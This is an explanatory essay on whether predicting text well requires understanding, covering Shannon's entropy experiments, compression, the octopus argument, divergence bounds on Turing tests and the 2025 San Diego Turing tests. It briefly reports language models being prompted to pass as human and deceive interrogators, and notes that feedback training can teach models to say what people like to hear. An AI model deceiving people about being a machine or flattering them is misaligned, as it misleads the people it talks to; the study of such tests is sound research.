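A human judge may ask the wrong questions or look for the wrong differences, but scoring a prediction doesn't require a judge. The score, called the loss, is calculated from the probabilities that a language model gave to the real text. Some researchers think it also reflects what a system has learned about the world. People's words depend on what is going on around them, so on this view, a system that predicts those words well enough must contain a model of whatever they are talking about.

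### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured how well people can predict text. A person who had never seen a passage guessed it one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and a space. After a wrong guess, they were told the right character and moved on to the next. In one passage, 89 of 129 guesses were right (69%). Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

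In another version, the person guessed until they found the right character, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. In a 102-character passage, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight characters took more than five guesses.

This list of numbers contains all the information in the passage. Shannon imagined giving it to a mathematically identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order. A 1 means the first guess is right and a 5 means the fifth is, so the twin can reconstruct the whole passage. Most of the numbers are 1s, so the list takes fewer bits to store than encoding each letter separately.

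Shannon used such numbers to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average loss per character of the best possible predictor. The numbers give only a range for the entropy. For example, suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. If every character is an 80/20 choice between two letters, the entropy is 0.72 bits per character. But the guessing results would be the same if 60% of the characters were certain and the other 40% were coin tosses between two letters, and the entropy would then be 0.4 bits.

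The main experiment used a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The person could see the previous 100 characters and guessed the next one correctly on the first try in 80 cases out of 100. Shannon calculated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The sample was small, and the proof of the lower limit assumes ideal guessing, but he was fairly confident of both limits apart from sampling error.

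By comparison, treating all 27 characters as equally likely gives a loss of 4.76 bits per character, and using a table of three-character sequences reduces this only to about 3.1. People did much better because they also used their knowledge of words, grammar and stock phrases, and could follow what the passage was about.

### Entropy, divergence and a cold bath

A model's expected loss has two parts:

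expected loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the true probabilities

The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log₂(p ÷ q) over real text, where p is the true probability of each token and q is the probability the model gave it. Since −log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p ÷ q), and the average of −log₂ p is the entropy, the expected loss is the entropy plus the divergence. The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. No model can reduce the entropy, so, as Cao and Vempala (2025) show in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, every improvement in expected loss is a reduction in divergence. For instance, the forecaster who gave heads a probability of 3/4 had an average loss of 1.21 bits per toss, of which 1 bit was the coin's entropy and 0.21 was divergence.

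A model that fails to track something the text depends on will therefore have a higher loss. Suppose someone in a conversation ran a bath at noon. It is now six, someone asks whether the bath is hot, and the next word will be "yes" or "no". Suppose also that in the training text, people ask this question equally often within minutes of running a bath and hours later. A model that ignores elapsed time can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that tracks the time gives "no" a probability of 0.95, so its loss is 0.07 bits if the answer is "no".

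Now suppose that 95% of people in this situation answer "no". The model that tracks time still has an average loss of 0.29 bits, the entropy of the answer, because its loss is 4.3 bits on the occasional "yes", perhaps from someone with a heated tub. The other model's average loss is 1 bit, so ignoring the time adds 0.71 bits of divergence whenever such a question comes up. Critics object that few tokens in a text depend on the world in this way.

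The model might also improve its prediction without tracking time, by learning that "no" tends to follow "noon", "six" and "hot". That rule would fail if the person had run the bath at half past five, or had poured tea into a flask at noon. Covering every object and every pair of times with separate rules would take a very long list. A model needs far fewer rules if it works out the elapsed time and applies the fact that hot things cool at different rates. Defenders of the view expect training on enough varied text to favour the solution with fewer rules, but the loss formula doesn't guarantee that a network will find it, so researchers also examine the internal workings of trained models.

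### Prediction as compression

Shannon's identical twins can be two computers running the same language model. One of them compresses a text and the other recovers it, using a method called arithmetic coding, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*:

1. The sender takes a line from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible first tokens, giving each a segment as long as its probability.
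2. The sender keeps the segment of the real first token and divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way.
3. After the last token, the sender transmits a short binary number that lies within the final segment.

The receiver's model gives the same probabilities, so the receiver can divide the line in the same way and find which segments contain the number. For the four-token reply with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, the final segment is 1/128 of the line. Identifying that segment takes about 7 binary digits, which is the reply's total loss in bits. Training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress.

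Delétang and colleagues tried this on a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The standard program gzip compressed it to 32.3% of its original size, and Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, compressed it to 8.9%. Llama 2's training data probably included much of Wikipedia, which would have helped. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the results on images and audio. Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

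These figures exclude the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. If the compressed Wikipedia file had to include Llama 2's weights, it would be 14 times as large as the original. A fair test of how much a model has inferred rather than memorized must account for the size of its weights in some way, because a large enough model could store the text.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that it works if the compressor preserves alphabetical order, so that texts earlier in alphabetical order get earlier codes. Arithmetic coding does this. A good predictor gives an order-preserving compressor that needs at most 2 extra bits per text, and a good order-preserving compressor gives an equally good predictor.

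Without that condition, a perfect compressor may be useless for efficient prediction if some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, and multiplying large primes seems to be one. Suppose a text gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. A compressor can store only the primes and multiply them to recover the product, but a predictor reads the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes.

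### Mahoney's argument and Hutter's prize

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed using compression as an alternative to the Turing test. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as completing "Roses are ___". If a machine could compute the probability P of any dialogue between people, it could also compute the probability of each possible answer a to a dialogue q that ends in a question:

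P(a given q) = P(q followed by a) ÷ P(q)

A machine that picked its answers with these probabilities would be indistinguishable from people. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney first assumes that the judge and the human witness would answer every question the same way, and that the judge would notice any different answer. Dropping either assumption makes the game easier for the machine, because the judge then either expects people to differ or misses some of the differences.

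No program in 1999 came close to Shannon's upper limit of 1.3 bits per character. The best of the seven Mahoney tested needed 1.86 for *Alice in Wonderland*. He also swapped pairs of letters, words or phrases in a Thomas Hardy novel, which disrupted its spelling, grammar or meaning without changing its length. The better a program had compressed the original, the more these swaps tended to increase the size of its output, so the better programs made more use of the structure of English. However, swapping phrases is a crude way of removing meaning, and it can't show whether a program represented anything outside the text.

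Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher and one of Delétang's co-authors, funds a prize for compressing the same gigabyte of Wikipedia. An entrant who beats the record by 3%, for example, wins 3% of a nominal €500,000 fund. The compressed file has to include the program that unpacks it, so entrants can't make the file smaller by storing text in the program.

*Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, illustrates the link between compression and understanding by deleting 12 words from a passage about web documents. Someone who knows no English can only guess that a missing word is one of those nearby. An English speaker can also work out that the number of types is "two", because the passage goes on to name two of them. Only someone who knows about markup languages is likely to guess "SGML". The more readers understand, the more words one can delete without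 losing information.

Hutter concludes that a program that restores text as well as a person does should count as having the same understanding. This treats understanding as an ability, so it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Searle.

Hutter also has a more general theory, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On Mahoney's account, Hutter proved in 2000 that the best strategy is to assume that the environment runs on the shortest program that fits everything observed so far. No computer can find this program in every case, but there is a practical version of the idea. Among possible models of some data, choose the one that minimises:

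length of the model + total loss on the data, both in bits

The first 1,000 digits of pi look random, and storing them one by one takes about 3,300 bits, but a short program can compute them all and correctly predict the next digit. The formula gives a reason to expect the rule about cooling to beat a long list of rules about baths and clock times. Developers don't usually count a model's length when they train it, but a model can't memorise everything in a very large training text, so training may still favour short rules to some extent.

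### The detective and the professor

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known example in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). He described a detective novel with many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective is about to announce who committed the crime, and the next word is the criminal's name. Sutskever argued that a system that predicts this word really well must have understood something significant about the story.

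If there are ten suspects, a model that can't tell them apart has a loss of 3.3 bits on the culprit's name. Narrowing them down to two reduces the loss to 1 bit, and giving the right name a probability of 0.95 reduces it to 0.07. A good guess about one novel is weak evidence, since the model's training data may include a review, or the model may have learned that the obvious suspect is usually innocent. Consistently good guesses about new novels would be harder to explain without some record of who was where and who had a motive.

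Sutskever added that understanding is a "nebulous" concept, while anyone can easily measure how well a system predicts the next word. Less than five months later he made a stronger claim, in an interview transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network learns a model of the world by predicting text. The more accurate its predictions, the more detailed that model becomes. He thought this could extend even to things people learn by sight. Networks trained only on text could tell that red is more like orange than like blue, because information about colours slowly leaks into what people write. A person hears only about a billion words in a lifetime, too few to learn much about colours this way, but a network can be trained on trillions.

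Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on the dangers of AI, discuss this view on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a physics professor who thinks silently about a student's question and then answers it. To predict the answer, a system has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what they know about physics and how they will apply it. The page concludes that a system that could predict such an answer the first time it appeared would have to be able to reason about new physics problems at least as well as the professor.

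This conclusion depends on how good the prediction is. A model could predict much of the professor's vocabulary and sentence structure without being able to solve the problem, and its average loss might still be low. The argument applies only to the words that give the solution, and only if no one else has already written the same thing. Even then, the system must be able to reach the professor's conclusion, but it doesn't have to take the same steps.

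*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers the common objection that a language model is "just" predicting the next word. Children learn addition partly by predicting what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but they do sums by thinking about numbers, not about the teacher's next word. Similarly, prediction describes what training rewards, not how the resulting system works. The comparison shows that training on prediction can produce a system that adds, but not that it has done so in any particular model.

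### Why a predictor needs more than an imitator

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text is generally harder than imitating it. An imitator has to produce one plausible reply, while a predictor has to give the right probability to every possible reply. He argues that a predictor of human text can therefore benefit from abilities that the writers didn't have.

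One of his examples is a list of large numbers with their prime factors. A person can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, and an imitator could do the same, but a predictor sees the product first and has to find the factors. His simplest example is a person who makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Making them up took no effort, but a mind that gave "mongo" a probability of 20% after hearing the first three words would have to know an extraordinary amount about the speaker. Its loss on the word would be only 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 bits if it could tell only that five letters were coming and treated every letter of the alphabet as equally likely.

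People make errors without trying, but predicting what a particular person will say requires knowing which errors that person will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone so well that she reproduces that person's mistakes, though she isn't necessarily as prone to error herself.

Human ability doesn't set a limit on prediction. Scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to record what they saw, but a predictor could lower its loss by working out the result in advance. Training would keep rewarding improvements until the model's loss reached the entropy of the text given what came before it, which may take far more ability than any person has. Sutskever also disputed, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the idea that next-token prediction can't surpass human performance.

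Some commenters under Yudkowsky's post accepted that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but objected to his conclusion that the models are predictors and not imitators, because we can't infer from a task's difficulty how much of it a system has mastered. One critic imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet a player who picks moves at random wins a third of the games. A language model might similarly have a decent loss without learning to make the hard predictions, and it would give the words after "ringa" low probabilities, as a person would.

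Sutskever became more cautious about what trained models can do. In November 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, a good score on text like the training data may be weaker evidence of how a model will handle new situations than his detective example suggests.

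### From low divergence to an undetectable machine

An ideal predictor would pass the Turing test, but nobody has one, so it matters how close to ideal a model has to be. Divergence provides an answer for a judge who questions one witness, who is equally likely to be a person or a machine. Let h be the chance that the judge calls a human witness human, and m the chance that the judge calls the machine human. Then:

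accuracy = ½h + ½(1 − m) = ½ + ½(h − m)

The largest value of h − m that any judge could achieve is the total variation distance between the human's replies and the machine's. A result known as Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence over the whole conversation. D is in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2, so 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. This gives:

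accuracy ≤ ½ + ½√(D/2)

Divergence adds up over the witness's tokens. The judge's questions add nothing, because the judge doesn't know who is answering and so would respond the same way to the same conversation. If the witness writes 200 tokens and the model's divergence is 0.0001 nats on each, D is 0.02 and even a perfect judge is right at most 55% of the time.

In a three-party test, the judge's advantage over chance can at most double, because two replacements are enough to make the witnesses change places. If a person is in the first seat and a machine is in the second, another copy of the machine replaces the person, and then a person replaces the machine in the second seat. Each replacement changes the chance of any given verdict by at most √(D/2).

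| Divergence per token (nats) | D over 200 tokens | Highest accuracy, one witness | Highest accuracy, three-party test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.002 | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.01 nats per token, the bound no longer guarantees that the judge will do badly, though the judge still may. A different inequality, which works better for large divergences, still allows a judge assessing one witness to be right about 96% of the time.

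These guarantees are hard to use because calculating a model's divergence requires knowing the entropy as well as the model's loss. Shannon's limits on the entropy of English are 0.7 bits per character apart. For tokens of about four characters, that is an uncertainty of roughly 2 nats per token, about 20,000 times the divergence that would guarantee 55%. The divergence also has to be small in the conversations this judge creates. A model could have a very low loss on ordinary text and still diverge sharply from people when someone types gibberish or asks about invented words.

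Cao and Vempala's method does not require knowing the entropy. It uses a checking program that reads a text up to some point, then reads the next k tokens and flags some continuations as wrong. The checker's advantage, α, is how much more often it flags the model's text than real text. One can lower the model's loss by at least α²/(4k) per token by making the flagged continuations less likely. For example, if a checker has an advantage of 10 percentage points over 100 tokens, the loss can be lowered by at least 0.000025 nats per token.

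The argument also works in reverse. Suppose developers train a model to the lowest loss possible for its size, then do the same with a slightly larger one, and the loss hardly falls. Then no checker below a certain size can have much of an advantage against the first model. If one did, the larger model could have used the same check to reach a lower loss. Developers can draw this conclusion without knowing what the checker would look for.

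This strengthens the bath example. A simple checker could flag replies that say a bath is still hot after six hours. If a model gave such replies much more often than people do, a somewhat larger model could achieve a lower loss. So a model with a low enough loss has to be right about as often as people are on anything about the world that a small program can check in a short stretch of text.

The theorem covers only recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots, and assumes that training finds the best network of a given size. The time such a network needs may grow exponentially with k. This may be unavoidable in some cases, such as factoring large numbers, where checking an answer is easy but finding one seems to be hard. The theorem also requires the text before the checked tokens to come from the training distribution, so a hostile interrogator could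 ask questions it doesn't cover.

### Fooling a judge without predicting people

A machine can pass the Turing test without predicting people well, although one that predicts them almost perfectly will pass. Mahoney showed that this can happen even when the judge knows exactly how often people give each answer. Suppose 60% of people answer a question with "blue", 30% with "green" and 10% with "orange". The judge picks the witness whose answers are less surprising on average, measuring surprise as minus the logarithm of each answer's probability. Human answers have an average surprise of 1.30 bits, but those of a machine that always says "blue" average 0.74 bits, so the judge mistakes the machine for the human.

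The machine's divergence from people is infinite because it gives no probability to "green" or "orange", which people sometimes say. A better judge could ask ten unrelated questions of this kind. The machine would give the most popular answer to all ten, which a person would do only about 0.6% of the time, so the judge could identify it.

Judges who don't know what people usually say are even easier to fool. The machine only has to match their expectations, and a character like Eugene Goostman may do that without resembling the average human witness. A machine can pass with such judges even if its replies diverge widely from what people usually say, so passing doesn't by itself show that it has the model of the world that good prediction is supposed to require.

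A machine that wins far more than half of its three-party games is not an ideal predictor of the people it competed against, because an ideal predictor would win half of them whatever the judges did. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games in the UC San Diego tests, 23 points above chance. Sampling error aside, the three-party bound implies that the model's divergence from the human witnesses was at least 0.1 nats per conversation.

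## The view that prediction can be good without understanding

Sceptics give four independent reasons why a language model could predict text well without understanding it. A model trained only on text may never connect words with the things they refer to. It can score well on average and still lack important knowledge. Different procedures can make the same predictions, and some may not involve understanding. Finally, intelligence may require something that prediction doesn't supply.

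### A dictionary, an octopus and a bear

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) gave two versions of his puzzle about learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. If the learner already speaks another language, the task is hard but perhaps possible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, relying on their own language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for a learner with no first language, and that a machine that only handles symbols is in this position.

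In his own solution, a learner first stores copies of what its senses receive, which let it tell one horse from another. It then picks out the features that horses share and other animals lack, which lets it name a horse. Once it has connected some words with things this way, it can learn others from definitions, such as "a zebra is a horse with stripes".

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the puzzle to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey. A model trained only to predict text is given the expressions but not what the speakers were trying to convey, so they concluded that it can't learn meaning from any amount of text.

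Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this view with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

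Bender and Koller gave A's request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" They also gave it "Three plus five equals", and none of its five continuations had the right answer. They argued that no pure language model could solve this problem. But GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text and released in 2020, the same year as their paper, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples.

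The octopus also had much less to learn from than a language model does. Two islanders chatting about their days might never mention how to fight a bear, whereas the internet has plenty of advice on it. Bender and Koller replied that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They assume that a system that hasn't learned meaning can only memorise, but GPT-3 could add pairs of numbers that it had probably never seen together.

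### What text reveals about the world

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photos without captions. They argued that the model couldn't answer if someone showed it a photo and asked how many dogs were jumping, because English text contains no information about which things in the world its words refer to.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tested something close to this. They took one model trained on text and another trained on images, and tried to match words to groups of photos without captions. Both models place cats closer to dogs than to aeroplanes, so the pattern of distances gives a clue. With ten categories there are 3,628,800 ways to pair words with groups, and the researchers chose the pairing that made the two patterns fit best. The best image model got 80% of the pairs right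 on one set of photos and 100% on another, while random pairing would average 10%. People had sorted these photos into groups beforehand. When a program did the sorting instead, the best accuracy was 51%.

So text contains some information about what words refer to. The method did worse with larger sets of categories, and the researchers don't expect it to work for abstract ideas such as freedom of speech, which have no obvious counterpart in images.

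Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found that a text-only model's internal representation of a word can change another model's answer about a photo. In each model, they calculated the change to the internal numbers that most strongly pushes the model towards a given word. They then used 1,446 words to find a rotation that converts one model's changes into the other's. They converted the text-only model's change from "dog" to "elephant", which they had left out of the fitting, and applied it while the second model processed a photo of a dog. The second model answered "elephant". The method also worked on image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Finding the rotation required matched words, so the result doesn't show that a text-only model could identify an elephant by itself.

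Text and vision models also agree less on fine detail than small experiments suggest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared which items each kind of model places closest together. Agreement about an item's few nearest neighbours fell as the collection grew from 1,024 items to millions, though agreement about broader neighbourhoods held steady. Text seems to carry rough information about how a thing relates to other things, but much less about its exact appearance.

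Another objection is that text records what people believe about the world, not the world itself. *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) raises this against Sutskever's claim that good prediction means understanding the reality behind the text. On this view, a model of text is at best a model of people's ideas, including those of people who think the Earth is flat. But people also write down what they see. Knowing when tomorrow's eclipse will happen helps in predicting a report of it, whatever anyone believes about the eclipse. The objection is strongest for subjects where many people repeat the same mistake and few check it.

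Many current models also train on images, and on feedback from people or from the results of their own actions, such as whether a program they wrote runs. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with other data, so their argument doesn't cover these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think images matter less than one might expect, because a model trained on captioned photos may learn only which words and pictures tend to occur together. They argue that feedback from people can connect even a text-only model's internal states with the things those states are about, but they don't claim that such a model understands anything.

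In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) still thinks that ChatGPT lacks the direct connection to the world that the senses provide. But he admits he is surprised by how much it can do without one, and suggests that language on this scale has regularities of its own that help it.

### What "stochastic parrot" claimed

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper is mostly about the risks of large language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in their training data. It describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities ("stochastic" means involving chance) and "without any reference to meaning". This description combines several claims, and some have held up better than others since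 2021.

The claim that models only stitch together sequences they have seen is out of date, unless it only means that they build new text from familiar words, which people also do. Bender and colleagues also wrote that the text a language model generates isn't based on any model of the world. This is no longer true of language models in general, since researchers have found internal models of simple worlds in some trained networks.

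They cited experiments on BERT, a language model from 2018, as evidence that no understanding was taking place. BERT had done well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers changed the questions so that particular words no longer gave away the answers. This was good evidence about BERT, but it can't show how a later model gets its answers.

They also argued that a model couldn't have learned to communicate, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Training changed with ChatGPT in 2022. As The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* explains, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model to score well with that network. Training now depends on how readers react. This may not give the model anything it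 wants to convey, and it can teach the model to say what people like to hear.

Other parts of the paper have held up better. Bender and colleagues said that readers make sense of a model's text by assuming that someone meant something by it, as the psychiatrists did with PARRY. This can explain why "Cool idea, great job!" seemed like a real answer to A, but not why a program written by a language model runs correctly. They also pointed out that no one can hold a model responsible for the truth of its statements, which is still a good reason for caution, however capable the model is.

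### How little a missing fact costs

The argument that good prediction requires a world model applies to sufficiently good prediction, but a model can score well on average while lacking important knowledge.

Suppose one word in a 100-token passage depends on a fact, and a model that hasn't learned the fact has 1 bit more loss on that word. Averaged over the passage, this adds only 0.01 bits per token. A loss of 2 bits per token would rise to 2.01, and the perplexity would rise from 4 to about 4.03.

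The model that hasn't learned the fact can even have the better score. If it models the writer's style better, and so predicts each of the other 99 tokens better by 0.02 bits, it gains 1.98 bits on those tokens and loses 1 bit on the remaining one. Its average loss is then 1.99 bits per token, lower than that of the model that has learned the fact.

Most facts matter far less often than once in 100 tokens. The table shows how much lacking a fact adds to a model's average loss, and roughly how much text it would take to distinguish that model from one that has the fact. Both estimates are based on the assumptions that lacking the fact adds 1 bit to the loss whenever the fact matters, and that the gap between the two models' losses otherwise varies randomly by about 1 bit from token to token.

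| The fact matters once in | Added loss (bits per token) | Tokens needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.01 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 400 million |
| 1 million tokens | 0.000001 | 4 trillion |

The octopus is an extreme case. If nearly all the islanders' messages are small talk, its average loss can be very low even though it can't predict the few words that A's life depends on, because emergencies are too rare to affect the average much.

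Defenders reply that further training must eventually recover these missing bits, because little else will be left to improve. Suppose a model's loss starts out 1 bit per token above the lowest possible, with 0.99 bits due to poor grammar and style and 0.01 bits due to the missing fact. Learning the fact would remove only 1% of the excess. Once training has reduced the grammar and style errors to 0.01 bits, the fact accounts for half of the remaining excess.

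This explains why later improvements in loss may reflect more knowledge than earlier ones of the same size. But a particular model may still not have learned a particular fact, since developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. A simple way to check is to measure the loss only on words that depend on the fact, or to ask the model about it. A few dozen well-chosen questions can reveal a gap that trillions of tokens of ordinary text would barely show. A Turing test interrogator can likewise ask about the bear straight away.

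### Different procedures, same predictions

Even a perfect score on familiar text wouldn't show how a model makes its predictions. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the following rule, where n is the position in the sequence, also produces the first four numbers:

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

For the first four positions, one of the brackets is zero, so the rule gives the even numbers. For the fifth, it gives 10 + 24 = 34. The first four numbers don't show which rule produced them, and infinitely many others also fit.

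Loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, so two models that assign the same probabilities to every test text have the same loss. In the bath example, a model that tracks the time and one that relies on the usual words would differ only on text where those words are misleading. The argument therefore applies even to a model with the lowest possible loss, as long as the test text includes no text of that kind.

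The best reply is that most shortcuts fail somewhere in varied training text. Suppose a shortcut fails in 1% of the relevant cases. The chance that it never fails in 1,000 independent cases in the training text is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so training would almost certainly penalise it, though only slightly. But if the shortcut fails in one case in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that it never fails in those 1,000 cases.

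The shortcuts that survive will therefore tend to fail only in very unusual situations. These failures may hardly matter in everyday use, and people rely on such shortcuts too, but they matter a great deal on unfamiliar tasks, and so for general intelligence. To find out which procedure a model uses, researchers have to test it on cases unlike its training text or examine its internal computations.

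### Whether compression can be intelligence

*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, a 2026 essay, argues against the bolder claim that intelligence simply is compression. It accepts that prediction and compression are equivalent, but objects that "you cannot compress your way to the choice of what to compress". The essay was submitted to the forum LessWrong, which automatically rejected it because the author had used AI to polish the writing.

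The essay distinguishes two senses of "compression". One is storing something that already exists, such as a file, in less space. The other is having a short recipe that produces something, as a short program produces the digits of pi. The essay argues that intelligence doesn't need the first, and that the second is far too common to explain intelligence, since even a crystal has a short recipe.

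The essay uses the crystal again to show that compression isn't enough for intelligence, because a crystal settles into a pattern with a very short description but isn't intelligent. By the essay's own distinction, though, the crystal doesn't compress anything, since it takes in no data and makes nothing shorter. The program gzip is a better example, because it compresses many kinds of files and nobody thinks it is intelligent. Someone who equates intelligence with compression could answer that gzip compresses text badly compared with a language model, and so has very little intelligence rather than none.

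The essay also discusses a short program that gives the same answers as Block's lookup table. It claims that the program would be no more intelligent than the table, because both follow a fixed policy and neither searches for answers. This is much less obvious for the program than for the table, because a short program that can answer whatever anyone types has to work the answers out somehow, and may well do so by searching. The two sides' disagreement is about whether such a program is intelligent.

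AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, has two parts. One predicts what will happen after each possible action, giving more weight to shorter programs that fit its observations. The other picks the action with the highest expected reward. Only the prediction is a form of compression. Similarly, you can't decide whether to take an umbrella from a perfect weather forecast alone, because the choice also depends on whether you mind getting wet. So even in Hutter's theory, an intelligent agent needs goals and a way of choosing actions as well as good predictions.

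The essay best illustrates choosing what to compress with the biblical story of King Solomon. Two women claim the same baby, and their testimony gives no reason to believe one over the other. Solomon orders the baby cut in two, and the real mother gives up her claim to save it. The essay argues that no compression of the testimony could have produced this test, because Solomon added something new.

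Solomon had to decide which of two women was a baby's mother. Their testimony couldn't settle it, but he also knew a lot about mothers. If each woman is equally likely to be the mother, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking them again gains nothing, since both will claim the baby. A good predictor of human behaviour could work out that the two women would respond differently to a threat to cut the baby in two, so making the threat could provide up to 1 bit. Prediction can therefore show which of two tests is better, but something still has to want the answer and think of the threat. Sutskever has suggested asking a good enough predictor what a person of great insight would do. That might produce the idea of the threat, but someone would still have to ask.

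Choosing what to predict also matters in practice. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, compared next-token prediction with a method that learns from better-chosen pairs of texts. Trained on the same body of text, their method needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same agreement with image models. People chose the method and the pairs, and they would not have learned to do so from a lower next-token loss.

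The essay therefore gives good reasons not to equate intelligence with compression, but they don't count against the weaker claim that predicting dialogue well requires a model of the world. The people who wrote the training text had already chosen what to write about, and a model has to predict those choices too.

### Evidence and the word "understand"

The arguments about missing facts and shortcuts explain why a low loss doesn't prove that a model knows something, but further tests of the model can show whether it does. Part of the grounding argument can also be tested. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough Turing test, so a text-only system that passed one would be evidence against their argument.

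The rest of the grounding argument concerns what "understand" means. If understanding requires recovering what a speaker meant to convey, or having something of one's own to convey, a model could answer every question about bears correctly and still not understand. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes this position, holding that meaning belongs only to the human side of a conversation with a machine. It bases this claim on what taking part in a shared practice of language requires, not on any limit of current technology, so no test result could refute it.

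Other writers use weaker senses of "understanding". *Understanding AI* (2024) concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal to credit the models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a human grasp of concepts. People who hold these views could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether to call what the models do understanding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) avoids the word for this reason.

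The objection to compression is mostly about the meaning of "intelligence" rather than "understanding". It would become a question of evidence if someone claimed that a system trained only to predict can't plan or invent a new method, because researchers could test that claim.

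## What human judges detect: the Turing tests of 2025 and 2026

An interrogator may fail to pick out the machine because it showed all the intelligence the questions called for, or because the questions called for very little and the interrogator judged by spelling and slang. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 help to separate these explanations. Researchers recorded what interrogators asked and the reasons for their choices, and compared how the same language models did with different conversational styles.

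### The San Diego experiments

The first experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used 126 students at UC San Diego, and the second used 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators knew that one witness was a person and the other a machine. They chatted with both on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

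The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1. All three models received a basic prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and supplied the rules and some recent news. GPT-4.5 and Llama also played some games with a longer prompt that added the persona of a young introvert who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows their win rates.

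| Machine | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
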